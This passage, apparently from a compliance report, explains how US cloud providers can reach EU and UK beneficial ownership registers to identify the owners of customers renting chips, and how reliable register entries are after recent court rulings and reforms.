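A provider's reasons for wanting the data may or may not qualify it for access. If Alder were paying through a chain of new companies with no visible source of funds, the provider could truthfully say that it suspected money laundering. But if a European subsidiary of an established Chinese group wanted to rent chips with its own legitimate earnings, the provider might have no grounds to suspect laundering. It would want the data in order to comply with a US export rule, and neither judgment recognized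 that as a reason for access.

This limit can be awkward when sanctions apply. On the day of the Italian ruling, the Court also decided *T Trust* (C-483/23), about four Italian companies whose parent company had been in a trust since 2007. The person who put it there stopped being a beneficiary on February 7, 2022, three weeks before the EU sanctioned that person. The Court held that the companies' assets could still count as that person's if he or she kept enough influence over them, even informally. A needlessly complex structure or a change made shortly before the sanctions could be evidence of such influence. Businesses that deal with such companies therefore have good reason to look behind the official owner, but the ruling, which concerned asset freezes, gave them no new right to search a register.

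US providers face a further problem because EU data protection law restricts sending personal data out of the EU. An exception covers registers that are open to people with a legitimate interest, but only if the user meets the register's conditions. A provider whose reason for access doesn't qualify could not rely on that exception either. The Luxembourg court had also asked whether open registers were compatible with the rule that data collected for one purpose should not be used for an incompatible one. The Court of Justice did not answer that question, which would matter if a provider used data collected to fight money laundering to enforce export controls.

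EU lawmakers could still create a separate right of access for security purposes. The Court held that transparency alone didn't justify public access, but it didn't say that preventing money laundering was the only objective that could. A law that let cloud providers look up one prospective customer at a time, with a fixed list of details and a record of each search, would avoid most of what the judges objected to in 2022. The legal case for access would be stronger if EU law also required providers to check their customers' owners, because the Court gave weight to the legal duties that banks already had. A duty under American law would probably carry less weight with a European court.

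## Whether a cloud provider can get into EU registers today

In most EU countries, a cloud provider that wants to know who owns a company has to apply to the register and show that it is trying to avoid money laundering. If it only wants to comply with a US export rule, the register may refuse. Many countries are late setting up the application procedure that EU law requires. Estonia is one of them, and anyone could still search for company owners there on November 20, 2026, according to Teige's *Estonia Misses EU Deadline on Company Ownership* (2026).

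After the 2022 judgment, EU lawmakers wrote new access rules in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as Directive 2024/1640 or the sixth anti-money-laundering directive. Under the Official Journal of the European Union's *Article 78 Transposition* (2024), member states have to put it into national law in stages:

- by July 10, 2025, a temporary rule giving access to people with a legitimate interest;
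- by July 10, 2026, detailed rules on who gets access and how;
- by July 10, 2027, most of the rest, including new duties to check entries.

The temporary rule, in *Article 74 Amendments to Directive (EU) 2015/849* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), put the 2015 condition back into the older directive but still didn't define a legitimate interest. The July 2026 rules defined it.

### Who has access

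Tax authorities, agencies that investigate money laundering and authorities that enforce EU sanctions have immediate, direct and free access to the registers. Agencies that only administer export controls are not among them. Obliged entities, such as banks, have access when they check their customers, and countries may charge them a fee to cover costs.

Everyone else must show a legitimate interest in preventing or fighting money laundering, terrorist financing or "predicate offences", the crimes that produce the money to be laundered. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Article 12 Specific access rules to beneficial ownership registers* (2024) lists groups that registers must presume to have one. Besides several kinds of public authority, they are:

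- journalists, civil society organizations and academics whose work is connected with fighting these crimes;
- people and companies likely to enter into a transaction with the company, who want to keep the deal free of money laundering;
- businesses outside the EU that need the data to check a customer under their own country's money laundering rules;
- suppliers of compliance products, if they pass the data only to obliged entities and authorities.

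Registers must also consider other applicants case by case.

### What an applicant files and what it receives

*Article 13 Procedure for the verification and mutual recognition* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) requires applicants to prove their identity and their function or occupation. Applicants other than journalists and civil society organizations must also show a connection with the specific company they are asking about. A provider therefore can't use Daniel's name to find everything he owns.

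Since November 10, 2026, registers have had to answer within 12 working days. A register that suddenly receives many requests may extend this twice, by 12 working days each time, and it gets another seven if it asks the applicant for more documents. The slowest lawful answer would therefore take almost nine weeks:

12 + 12 + 12 + 7 = 43 working days

A successful applicant receives a certificate valid for three years, and the register must answer its later requests within seven working days. Registers in other member states must accept the certificate as proof of what the applicant does, but the applicant must still show its connection with each new company.

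The register then releases the same details about the owner as under the 2015 directive. These include the nature and size of the stake but not the owner's home address or identity document number. Journalists, civil society organizations and foreign authorities also receive past ownership data and a description of the ownership structure. Businesses checking a future customer get neither, although the description is the part most likely to name a parent company.

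A company with no beneficial owner to report must file a statement explaining this, along with details of its senior managers. Authorities can read the statement, and so can obliged entities under certain conditions. The directive doesn't give other users a right to see it, so a cloud provider might find an entry with no owner and no explanation.

A register may refuse a request only on these grounds:

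- the applicant didn't supply the necessary documents;
- it didn't show a legitimate interest;
- the register has a reasonable concern that the applicant will use the data for something else;
- the owner is exempt, for example because of a risk of kidnapping or because the owner is a child;
- the applicant's certificate from another country doesn't cover the purpose of the request;
- the applicant is outside the EU and sending it the data would break EU data protection law.

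The register must give its reasons, and the applicant can challenge them. A register can also revoke access later if one of these grounds comes to light.

Registers must not alert a company when somebody looks it up, but they record who searched, and an owner can find out by asking. The directive exempts journalists and civil society organizations from having their identities disclosed to owners, but not businesses. Daniel could therefore learn that a cloud provider had checked him, but only after the search.

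### Four ways in for a cloud provider

#### As an obliged entity

Access as an obliged entity would be the easiest route, but cloud providers are not obliged entities under Regulation 2024/1624. The regulation's list includes banks, auditors, estate agents and crypto-asset businesses. A cloud group may own a payments company that is on the list, but that company can use its access only to check its own customers.

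A member state can extend the money laundering rules to another sector if it finds a specific risk there, but the European Commission must first assess whether the extension is justified. Extending the rules to cloud companies would give them access to the registers but also impose the same anti-money-laundering duties that banks have. From July 2027, obliged entities (those the rules cover) must consult the register when they verify a customer's owners, according to Transparency International EU's *European Union's regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026).

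A US provider can't use the category for foreign businesses with anti-money-laundering duties either, because US law doesn't impose those duties on cloud companies. The customer checks that BIS proposed in 2024 probably wouldn't qualify even if finalized, because they rest on emergency powers over foreign dealings.

#### As a business about to deal with the company

This route fits a cloud provider best. According to the directive's preamble, lawmakers wanted anyone planning to do business with a company to be able to check that it isn't involved in money laundering. If an Estonian or Austrian company asks to rent chips, the provider is likely to enter into a transaction with it and can show the order as proof. A provider that already screens customers for stolen cards and suspicious payments can honestly say that it wants to keep criminal money out of its sales.

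However, the wording refers to a deal that is likely to happen, so a register might not accept a contract that the provider signed two years ago as the basis for a request. That could be a problem for overseas data centers, which US rules require to review existing customers by February 2027. A renewal or a new order would be a better basis.

The presumption also covers only the company the provider is dealing with. If Alder were British and Birch were in Luxembourg, the provider would have a transaction with Alder but not with Birch. It could still ask for Birch's entry, but it would have to persuade the Luxembourg register that it had a legitimate interest in a customer's shareholder.

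#### Through a data supplier

Banks often buy ownership data from commercial screening services instead of searching every register. These services have their own right of access, but only for products that they provide exclusively to obliged entities and authorities, and they must show that they need the data for a contract with such a customer. A cloud provider is neither an obliged entity nor an authority, so a screening service can't use this right to serve it.

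Suppliers can still sell cloud providers data from other sources, such as ordinary company records and registers that remain open. A provider that buys a report should ask where each owner's name came from and when the supplier collected it. Otherwise, the provider could be relying on a copy made before the 2022 judgment.

#### Through the customer

The provider can also ask the customer for a recent extract of its own register entry, if the country issues them. A customer that wants four thousand chips has a strong reason to cooperate. The provider then doesn't have to apply for access or meet the directive's conditions for it, though data protection law still applies to the owner's details.

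But the customer could alter the document or send one from before a change of owner, so the provider would need a way to confirm with the register that the extract was genuine and current. The provider would also have to ask for the ownership structure if the extract didn't include it.

### Whether sanctions and export controls count

The presumption for businesses covers links to money laundering, its predicate offences and terrorist financing, so it can cover links to a breach of a trade restriction if that breach is a predicate offence. Directive 2024/1226 requires member states to make intentional breaches of EU sanctions a crime, and according to its preamble, these breaches will count as predicate offences for money laundering. The directive covers banned services as well as banned goods.

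Suppose EU sanctions barred the provider from serving a Russian company, and the provider suspected the company was behind an Estonian customer. The provider's interest in the customer's owners would fit the 2024 access rules even if the customer was paying with legitimate earnings.

Whether a breach of the EU's ordinary export licensing rules counts as a predicate offence depends on national criminal law, because the sanctions directive covers only breaches of restrictions that the EU has adopted as part of its foreign policy. The directive treats goods with both civilian and military uses more strictly than other goods, but only if an EU sanction bans the trade. It doesn't cover the US headquarters test, which is not an EU restriction.

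A provider that gives compliance with § 744.24 as its reason for applying therefore risks refusal. If it instead applies because of a real concern about money laundering, it could learn from the register that a customer's owner lives in Shenzhen. The register's operator might object if the provider then used the data for its export review, since use for an unconnected purpose is a ground for refusing or revoking access. But under US law, the provider couldn't safely ignore what it had learned. Neither set of rules settles this conflict, so a provider should get legal advice before applying.

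Member states could solve the problem themselves. According to the directive's preamble, they should be able to allow other uses of ownership data, as long as a law provides for them and they are necessary and proportionate to a public interest. A country that hosts large data centers could let their operators use the data to check customers for export control purposes.

### How far countries have got

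The Commission has twice sent letters of formal notice, the first step toward suing a member state, over these access rules. On September 25, 2025, it wrote to 11 countries about the July 2025 deadline, according to MLex's *Eleven EU states pressed to fully implement money-laundering rules* (2025). On September 25, 2026, it wrote to 18 countries about the July 2026 deadline. Seven countries, including Germany and Estonia, received both letters.

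The 18 countries had two months to reply. In *Two months on*, Abbott Pugh (2026) tracked their progress to November 25, 2026. Austria had brought new rules into force, and Greece had passed a law but not opened its access route. Germany, Poland and the Netherlands had bills in parliament, Bulgaria had finished a public consultation and Estonia had announced a change of plan. He found no new step in the other 11. The Commission can next issue a reasoned opinion and then take a country to the Court of Justice.

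A country can receive a letter even if some people have access to its register. France and Luxembourg were already giving access to people with a legitimate interest, but they received letters because their laws didn't yet match the directive or they hadn't notified the Commission properly.

The best evidence of what applicants experience is older. Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* describes the group's attempts to get data from the 14 countries that had legitimate interest procedures in September 2025. Sweden gave instant access to users with an accepted electronic ID, and Belgium answered in under a week. France and Austria took around 20 days. Germany had not answered a request made in March, and Hungary refused after four months.

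Ireland refused on the same day, because it gave access only to data on companies with links to convicted people or assets in high-risk countries. Few cloud customers would meet that condition. Hungary had asked for proof of close ties to the company, such as legal, family or business ones, so a provider with a draft contract might have had a better chance of getting access there than an anti-corruption group. Neither country was among the 18 that received letters in 2026, and they may have changed their rules since the test.

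Nearly all the online portals required a national or EU electronic ID, which would shut out most applicants from the United States. France and Germany let people register without one, but France asked organizations for a number that only French entities have. Spain accepted requests only in Spanish, and no ID worked with its login. Lithuania required answers to more than 20 questions before it would sign a contract for general access. Eight of the 14 countries charged a fee or planned to, mostly a few euros per extract.

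The 2024 directive should remove some of these obstacles. Under its preamble, member states should not discriminate by nationality or country of residence when they identify applicants, and the Commission can set standard forms. But obstacles were common even when registers were open. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) reports that 14 member states formally kept public access right after the 2022 judgment, but that users often had to identify themselves, pay, and download entries one at a time.

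| Country | Who could get in, late 2026 | Status of the July 2026 rules on November 25, 2026 | Waiting time and fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Anyone | Late; the government is drafting restrictions | Immediate, with no application |
| Austria | Applicants with a legitimate interest | In force since November 5 | 12 working days under the new rules; €4 per extract in September 2025 |
| Germany | Applicants with a legitimate interest | Bill in parliament | No answer after about six months in the 2025 test; €1.65 plus tax per extract |
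| Malta | Applicants with a legitimate interest | Not among the 18 countries that received a letter | Applications by email and a €5 fee in September 2025 |
| Czechia | Closed to the general public since December 2025 | Late; no new step since the Commission's letter | Not in the 2025 test |

Austria looks like the best model for a provider. According to Abbott Pugh, it has binding time limits, issues decisions valid across the EU and produces certificates automatically. Its rules were a month old in early December, so there is little evidence yet of how it treats businesses.

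#### Shareholder records

Estonia and Latvia kept ownership data open after 2022 by relying on other laws. That became riskier on September 3, 2026, when the Court of Justice of the European Union decided a case that 17 minority shareholders had brought in Latvia. Latvia published the names, identification numbers and contact details of every shareholder in a public limited company, and anonymous users could download them in bulk. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026), the Court of Justice ruled that EU law doesn't require countries to publish details of all these shareholders. It also ruled that EU law forbids putting their personal data online without any condition on access, even for a recognized public purpose. The purposes that the Latvian court had identified included enforcing sanctions.

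Latvia sharply limited access to these shareholder records in November, according to *Латвия ограничит доступ к данным об акционерах* (2026), an article in the Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости. In June, the newspaper had reported in *Латвия оставит данные о бенефициарах публичными, Эстония ограничит доступ* (2026) that Latvia had found a legal way to keep its separate beneficial ownership data open. The September judgment may put that solution at risk too.

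The judgment should interfere less with the search for a parent company, because it protects personal data and a corporate shareholder's name normally isn't personal data. A country could hide individual shareholders like Clara and still publish corporate ones like Birch.

### Checking an Estonian company

Suppose an Estonian company called Cedar asks to rent two thousand chips from a US cloud provider. Eva, who lives in Tallinn, owns 30 percent of Cedar. A company in Cyprus owns the other 70 percent, and that company belongs to a Chinese group whose shareholders all have small stakes. Cedar has reported only Eva as a beneficial owner.

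Under the rules in force in November 2026, the provider can look up Cedar in Estonia's e-Business Register without applying. Within minutes it would find Eva's name and at least the details that the temporary EU rule requires, including the size of her stake. It would then know that the other 70 percent was unexplained. The provider could also search the register by person, as Teige describes, to find out whether Eva owns other companies that are placing their own orders.

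Estonia had planned to end this on July 10, 2026. The e-Business Register's *Change in access to beneficial ownership data from 10 July 2026* said users would have to log in as contractual partners with the Finance Ministry's approval. The restrictions would also have covered automated queries, which a large provider would want to use, and the register would have stopped publishing owners' data in open data files.

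On November 19, the Estonian cabinet acknowledged that it had missed the July deadline for the change, according to Teige. By then, the finance and justice ministries were working on a new draft. Деловые ведомости's *Минфин вернулся к идее засекретить бенефициаров* (2026) describes a system in which each user would need to file a request and get the Finance Ministry's permission.

If Estonia adopts the directive's procedure, the same check would go roughly like this:

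1. On a Monday, the provider files proof of its identity and business, the draft contract with Cedar, and an explanation of why it wants to rule out money laundering.
2. The register has to answer by Wednesday of the third week, or by Friday of the fourth week if it asks for more documents. It could take longer if many other people had applied.
3. If the register agrees, the provider receives Eva's name, month and year of birth, country of residence, nationality and 30 percent stake.
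4. The provider keeps its certificate for three years. If another Estonian company places an order, it can expect an answer within seven working days.

The provider would get much the same information about Eva as it can today, but weeks later, and it could no longer search for her other companies. Her entry would not name the Cypriot company or the Chinese group in either case. The provider would have to look for them in Cedar's ordinary company record or ask Cedar.

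The register might also refuse because the provider is in the United States. Under the directive's preamble, registers should consider whether an exception in EU data protection law allows sending the data there. An application from the provider's European subsidiary would avoid this ground for refusal, but the subsidiary would have to consider the same question if it sent Eva's details to the US headquarters.

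### What linking the registers adds

The EU connects its national registers through an online system called the European Central Platform. The data stays in the national registers, and the platform is meant to let users reach them from one place. The Commission can set common technical rules for identifying users and taking payments, so a provider might not have to learn 27 different procedures.

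The link helps more with finding an entry than with getting permission to read it, because each register still makes its own decision about access. If the provider learned that a Cypriot company owned most of Cedar, it could look for that company through the platform. But Cypriot officials could ask why a business dealing only with Cedar needed the entry, and the provider's Estonian certificate wouldn't show why. The platform also doesn't connect entries along an ownership chain, so finding Cedar doesn't automatically lead a user to its parent.

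Linked registers will cover more foreign companies from July 2027. Under Regulation 2024/1624, a company from outside the EU will have to register its beneficial owners in a member state if it becomes the customer of an obliged entity there, buys real estate or wins a public contract. Transparency International EU notes that Germany and Latvia already require this. The Singapore customer would have to register its owners in Germany if it opened an account with a bank in Frankfurt. A provider could then find an official record of Ms A there even if it had no access to one in Singapore.

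## How register entries are checked and how often they are wrong

A provider that obtains a register entry still has to decide whether to believe it. Companies write their own entries, and some governments check them much more thoroughly than others. The UK's register is the best to study because anyone can download it and because company directors and owners have had to prove their identity since November 2025. Most British companies have now complied. The identity checks make it harder to invent an owner or borrow a stranger's name, but they do little to stop a willing nominee like Clara.

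### Four things a register can check

Suppose Alder is a British company that names Clara as its owner, although Daniel is the real one. Officials could check four things about the entry:

1. **The form is complete.** Alder has filled in every required field.
2. **The person exists.** There is a real Clara with that date of birth and a genuine passport.
3. **The person agreed.** Clara herself has confirmed the role, so nobody is using her name without her knowledge.
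4. **The person is the owner.** Clara owns or controls Alder and isn't acting for somebody else.

The check on existence would catch an invented owner, and the check on consent should catch a stolen identity, but only the check on ownership would catch Alder.

| Check | US register | UK register | EU registers under the 2024 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The form is complete | The company supplies the required details and certifies the report | Companies House can query or reject a filing | Officials compare the filing with a minimum checklist |
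| The person exists | The company supplies the number and image of an identity document | Identity check, compulsory since November 2025 | Officials must verify the entry; the rules don't fix a method |
| The person agreed | No general check | The person supplies a personal code for the role | No specific step |
| The person is the owner | No routine check | No routine check, but Companies House can ask questions | Officials can demand documents and inspect offices |

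FinCEN collected identity documents that it could have used to check that owners existed. But when it wrote its 2023 access rule, it was still considering how to verify reports, and it relied on each company to certify that its report was true. The closest it came to checking that people consented to being listed as owners was the optional FinCEN identifier, which a person had to request.

The EU's 2024 rules are the strictest, at least as written. *Article 10 Central beneficial ownership registers* (2024), part of Directive 2024/1640, requires registers to verify entries when companies file them and regularly afterwards, with more checks where the risk is higher. Officials can ask a company or its owners for board minutes, partnership agreements and powers of attorney, inspect the company's offices, and request information from registers outside the EU. If an entry looks wrong, they can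 refuse or suspend the company's certificate of registration, and countries must provide for fines or similar measures.

These powers could expose Daniel if he votes Clara's shares through a power of attorney, because an official who obtained the document would see his name. The registers must also hold information on nominee arrangements, so if Alder were European, it couldn't lawfully leave out Clara's role. But countries don't have to apply these duties until July 2027, and the European Commission's recommendations on how to verify entries aren't due until July 2028. It's too early to know how many entries officials will investigate beyond the paperwork.

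Registers must also compare their entries with EU sanctions lists and mark any company that a sanctioned person owns or controls. Everyone with access will see the mark, including a cloud provider that has shown a legitimate interest. But if Daniel were under sanctions and the entry named Clara, the register would not mark the company.

### How discrepancy reports work

Officials can't investigate every company, so governments also rely on banks to tell them when an entry looks wrong. The European Union's *Article 24 Reporting of discrepancies with information contained in beneficial ownership registers* (2024) sets out the procedure that will apply from July 2027. A bank or other obliged entity that finds a conflict between the register and its own customer checks must report it within 14 calendar days, stating who it believes the owner is and why.

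If a discrepancy is a typing error, a different spelling of a foreign name or an out-of-date entry with an innocent explanation, a bank may ask the customer about it before reporting it. If the bank concludes that the entry is wrong, it invites the customer to correct it, and reports the discrepancy if the customer doesn't. Banks can't use this option for higher-risk customers.

The register then has 30 working days, or longer in complex cases, to take appropriate steps to resolve the conflict. Until the conflict is resolved, the entry must carry a notice that somebody has reported a discrepancy. Suppose a bank notices that Daniel approves all of Alder's payments and reports this to an EU register that lists Clara. A cloud provider that looked up Alder the next month could see the notice. The directive requires only a mention that a discrepancy exists, so the provider might not learn Daniel's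 name, but it would know to ask more questions.

The 30-day deadline does not apply when a cloud provider discovers Daniel by itself, because it covers only reports from authorities and obliged entities, and cloud companies are neither. The provider can still ask Alder to correct its entry and refuse the order until it does.

Discrepancy reports work only when the bank's information comes from somewhere other than the register, because a bank that copies the owner's name from the register will find no conflict. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority (AMLA) put a draft standard on this out for consultation in February. *Article 10 Reasonable measures for verification of the beneficial owner* (2026) would require obliged entities, such as banks, to verify an owner using at least one other kind of source, such as a different public register.

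British law also makes banks and other regulated businesses report material discrepancies to the company register. US banks have no such duty.

### How the UK register changed

The UK register lists beneficial owners as "people with significant control" (PSCs). They include anyone who holds more than 25 percent of a company's shares or votes. Companies have had to name their PSCs since 2016, and Companies House, the government agency that runs the register, publishes the entries for free.

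For years Companies House published more or less what it received. Global Witness, in *UK government's no questions asked approach to companies* (2019), blamed this on a lack of legal powers and resources. The anti-corruption group Spotlight on Corruption notes in *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) that the register has listed directors called Jesus Christ and Darth Vader.

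Parliament changed the role of Companies House with the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. According to the agency's outline of the reforms, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* (2024), the registrars must now try to ensure that the register is accurate and doesn't create a false or misleading impression. Since March 4, 2024, they have been able to query new filings, remove false information and share more data with the police.

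#### The identity check

Identity checks began as a voluntary service in April 2025 and became compulsory on November 18, 2025. Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026), which it presented to Parliament in June, describes a process that works roughly like this:

1. A director or owner proves who they are. Most use an online government service called GOV.UK One Login. Others go through an authorized corporate service provider, which is a business such as an accountancy firm that a UK anti-money-laundering body supervises.
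2. The person receives a unique personal code.
3. The person or the company supplies the code for each role, and the public record then marks the person as verified in that role.

By March 31, 2026, Companies House had issued 3.81 million codes. Authorized providers had carried out 783,000 of the checks.

The director of a new company must pass the check before the company can be registered, and the owner has 14 days after that. A three-week-old British company like Alder should therefore already have a verified owner. Existing directors had to comply when their company filed its next confirmation statement, the annual form confirming that its details are correct. Owners who weren't directors had a separate deadline based on their birthday. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control* (2026) gives the example of somebody born on February 24,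 who had from February 1 to February 14 to supply the code.

A company can name another company as its controlling owner, and the officers of that corporate owner don't yet have to verify their identity. A customer could use this gap by putting a company between itself and its owner. Companies that serve as directors of other companies don't yet have to verify their identity either. In *Identity verification and other company law aspects* (2025), DLA Piper expected the government to include both groups in late 2026 or 2027, but Spotlight on Corruption reported in June 2026 that ministers had given no timeline.

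#### How many have complied

Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026), published on the anniversary of the launch, reports that around 90 percent of live companies had complied and more than 12 million appointments had been verified. An appointment is one person's role in one company, so somebody who runs three companies counts three times. Salvador's *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (2026) puts the share of compliant companies at 88.1 percent on November 11, 2026, with another 11.4 percent on what the agency called a route toward compliance or enforcement.

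This measure probably reflects checks on directors more than on owners, because it covers the requirements for a confirmation statement, on which a company confirms that its directors have passed the check. *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) cites official figures showing that 55 percent of directors but only 42 percent of people with significant control (PSCs) had supplied their codes by the end of June. Spotlight on Corruption learned through a freedom-of-information request that 183,000 controlling owners had missed their deadline by May. The share of verified owners must have risen since June, because many deadlines fell later in the year, but the November announcement gives no separate figure for them.

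A provider can assess one customer without the national average, because the public record shows whether each director and owner has verified their identity. Companies House also plans to add a note to the records of companies where someone has missed the legal deadline.

#### What Companies House has removed

Companies House has also been removing false information. The table compares the figures in its *Then and now* (2025) with those in the progress report to Parliament. Both appear to give totals since March 2024.

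| Addresses that Companies House had removed | October 2025 | March 31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' registered offices | 82,600 | 151,000 |
| Directors and other officers | 66,900 | 119,000 |
| Owners | 55,100 | 95,200 |

By March 2026 Companies House had also removed 22,900 documents and blacked out personal details in 77,900 incorporation documents, where somebody had used a person's information without consent. Its *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) presents several of the same totals as the work of a single year, which can't be right if the October figures are correct.

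These removals prove that the register contained a lot of false information, but they don't show how much is left. The totals would rise if fraud increased or if the agency looked harder. The removals also mostly concern addresses and stolen details, and removing a false address doesn't establish who owns the company.

The agency also blocked 26,797 suspicious filings before publication in the year to March 2026, up from 10,588 the year before. The latest total included 9,556 applications to set up companies, equal to a little over 1 percent of the number it accepted.

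#### Enforcement

Companies House sent 983,000 letters about missed identity checks between November 2025 and May 2026, according to Spotlight on Corruption. The group noted that fines are capped at £2,000 and warned that the letters would achieve little without tougher action. The first prosecutions followed in September, according to *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) from the Insolvency Service, which investigates corporate misconduct. In the year to March 2026, Companies House referred 231 cases of all kinds to the Insolvency Service, leading to 19 investigations.

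One investigation especially relevant to cloud providers concerned three connected firms that had helped to register more than 11,000 British companies for overseas clients, most of them in China. The firms carried out no money laundering checks, and investigators found that thousands of the companies had no real presence in the UK. Many used a single address where the mail piled up. The High Court shut down the three firms. A cloud provider that saw only a British company with a British address might not have thought to ask whether the customer had a Chinese parent.

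On March 13, 2026, Companies House learned that a registered user of its online filing service might be able to see and change another company's details without permission, according to ACCA's *The latest Companies House updates*. The agency stopped filings on the system that day and had reopened it by March 16. Anthony Collins' *Do you need to check your Companies House records* (2026), a law firm's note, reported that Companies House didn't know exactly which records anyone had viewed or altered, although it had assured users that documents already on file were unchanged.

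### What an identity check cannot show about a nominee

Suppose Clara goes through the new process for Alder. She scans her passport, the app matches her face to the photograph, and she supplies her code. The public record then marks her as verified. The check is genuine, but Companies House hasn't asked who paid for the shares or seen the agreement to vote them as Daniel instructs. Like a US bank, it has confirmed Clara's identity and accepted Alder's statement that she is the owner.

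The check has some use against nominees. Clara has to put her real name to the claim, so investigators know whom to question if it turns out to be false. Some people who would lend their name for a fee may refuse once they have to show a passport. The personal code should also help Companies House connect one person's roles across many companies, which makes a professional nominee easier to spot.

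But other nominees will still agree if they are paid enough. In March 2026, Companies House discovered that criminals had used social media to find people in a community in Northern Ireland, paid them for their personal details, and used those details to set up companies. A criminal who has only somebody's details would struggle to pass a face check, but could pay the same person a bit more to complete it.

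Daniel might also find a dishonest firm to help him. Companies House lists complicit authorized providers among the common forms of abuse, along with front directors and shell companies. By the end of March 2026, it listed 56 providers whose authorized status had ceased and 74 whose status it had suspended.

The word "verified" could make matters worse if users misunderstand it. In a February 2026 survey for Companies House, 86 percent of businesses agreed that the reforms would make its data easier to trust. That is reasonable if they mean trusting that the people on the register exist. But a provider that took the "verified" mark next to Clara's name as proof of ownership would make the same mistake as before the reform, with more confidence.

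### What studies have found

Researchers look for errors mainly by searching a register for impossible or suspicious entries, or by comparing it with another database. Neither method usually reveals the true owner, so the results are better evidence of missing and implausible data than of how often companies name the wrong person.

#### Global Witness, 2018 and 2019

The campaign group Global Witness did the best-known early work on checking the UK company register. For its 2018 study, it and volunteers from the data science charity DataKind UK searched more than 10 million records for mistakes and warning signs and compared the register with other datasets, according to ICIJ's *Loopholes in UK company register show crime can still flourish, study finds* (2018).

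About 87 percent of companies, almost 3.6 million, had named at least one owner. Global Witness (2018) also found:

- more than 335,000 companies that declared they had no beneficial owner;
- 345 companies with an owner who had been disqualified as a director;
- 7,848 companies that shared an owner, officer or postcode with a company suspected of money laundering.

The study became famous for finding infants listed as owners. Comsure's *Analysing the UK Register* (2021), which reproduces some of the findings, reports about 4,000 owners under the age of two, including one who had not yet been born. The unborn owner must be a mistake, but a baby can lawfully own shares, so some of the others may have been correct entries for family companies.

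A year later, Global Witness repeated the exercise with much the same result. Its report *UK faces serious corruption and money laundering risks* found that 336,224 companies declared no owner and 6,711 had an owner who controlled more than 100 companies, which suggests the owner was a nominee. Tax Research UK's *The UK is still failing to enforce company law* (2019) adds that the study also found 487 companies in circular structures in which they appeared to control themselves, and 8,872 that named a foreign company as their ultimate owner, which probably broke the rules.

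Not all of the 336,224 companies that declared no beneficial owner were wrong, because a company whose owners all hold small stakes can truthfully declare none. Sharing a postcode with a suspected money launderer proves nothing by itself. False entries could also go unnoticed, because a company that named a plausible nominee with only one or two companies would have looked normal. The studies show that nobody was checking the entries in 2018 and 2019, but they can't provide an error rate for that period, let alone for the register today.

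#### Overseas owners of UK property, 2023

In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the UK created a separate Register of Overseas Entities for foreign companies that own British land. *Catch Me If You Can* (Advani, Poux and colleagues, 2023) compared this register with the government's land records and found 152,000 properties in England and Wales owned by overseas entities. For 109,000 of these, or 71 percent, essential information about the beneficial owners was missing or not public.

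LSE's *Over two thirds of properties held by overseas shell companies remain anonymous* (2023) counts 15,000 properties whose companies weren't on the register at all and another 39,000 whose companies had registered but left out essential information. Even the police therefore had no name for the owners of these 54,000 properties, about 35 percent of the total. For roughly 55,000 more, the authorities had the information but the public didn't. A cloud provider would have found ownership information missing about twice as often as an investigator.

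Most of the information missing from the register was left out lawfully. KYC AML Guide's *Flaws in Register for Overseas Entities*, a summary of the study, attributes 87 percent of the gaps to the scope of the legislation, 6 to 9 percent to rule-breaking and 4 to 7 percent to out-of-date or poor records. Better enforcement alone would have filled only a small share of the gaps.

The study is three years old. The public still can't see most information about trusts, but since August 31, 2025, people have been able to apply for it. By the end of March 2026, Companies House had received 27 applications and approved 8. It had also issued 445 penalty notices, worth £23 million, for failing to register, and later reversed, waived or written off 144 of them.

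#### More recent evidence

Open Ownership's *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register* is a newer analysis of the whole UK register, covering about 5.2 million individual owners and 6.1 million entities. Open Ownership left out dissolved companies and ownership that had ended, and merged duplicate records of the same person. It then looked for unusual patterns, for example among entities that list no individual owner.

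In the most extreme case, one person was listed as the beneficial owner of 1,296 entities. Earlier investigations had linked this person to an agent that sells "shelf companies", which it registers in advance and keeps dormant until somebody buys them. Such an entry could be accurate while the agent still owns the company, but it becomes false if the company is sold and nobody updates the register. A provider should therefore be wary of a customer whose listed owner has hundreds of other companies.

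Tax Policy Associates, a British think tank, has published one of the few available error rates, although it concerns addresses and not owners. It estimated that 0.07 percent of active companies with at least one UK director had given a false address, compared with 1.2 percent of those with no UK director. The second group was about 17 times as likely to give a false address, and with sampling errors of 0.01 and 0.11 percentage points, the gap is far too large to be due to chance. US rules on foreign customers are aimed mainly at companies in this group, so an average for the whole register would make it look more reliable than it is for a cloud provider's purposes. Even so, the study detected no false address for almost 99 percent of the companies with no UK director.

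None of this work takes a random sample of entries and independently establishes who the owners are. Doing so would be slow and expensive because it would require tracing money and reading private agreements. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, may provide better evidence in *Reforms to Companies House*, due in spring 2027. The report will examine whether the reforms are improving the register's quality and reliability. Until then, the best figures after the reform come from Companies House itself, and they count checks and removals but do not measure accuracy.

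### Careless errors and deliberate concealment

An entry can be wrong because somebody mistyped a date of birth or because somebody is hiding who owns the company. Error counts don't distinguish between the two, though they call for different responses. In the UK, identity checks have led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and uncovered 14,000 inaccurate addresses for owners. Most of these errors were probably careless, since honest people usually correct a mistake when they notice it, and a person who had lied about owning a company would have little reason to correct the details.

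Other evidence is ambiguous. In the two weeks after identity checks became compulsory, companies reported 18,200 changes to their owners, almost twice as many as in the same period of 2024. Applications to close companies rose by 24 percent over the following months. Some companies were surely catching up on overdue paperwork, while others may have been removing nominees who were unwilling to prove their identity. Companies House hasn't published how many belong in each group.

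Deliberate fraud is easier to identify when it has a victim. The people whose details Companies House blacked out in 77,900 documents had not agreed to appear there. In another case, five companies with no genuine business filed false accounts, some of them forged, claiming turnover of up to £642 million. They named real accounting and law firms as their auditors without the firms' knowledge. A cloud provider that relied on public accounts might have concluded that these companies could afford thousands of chips.

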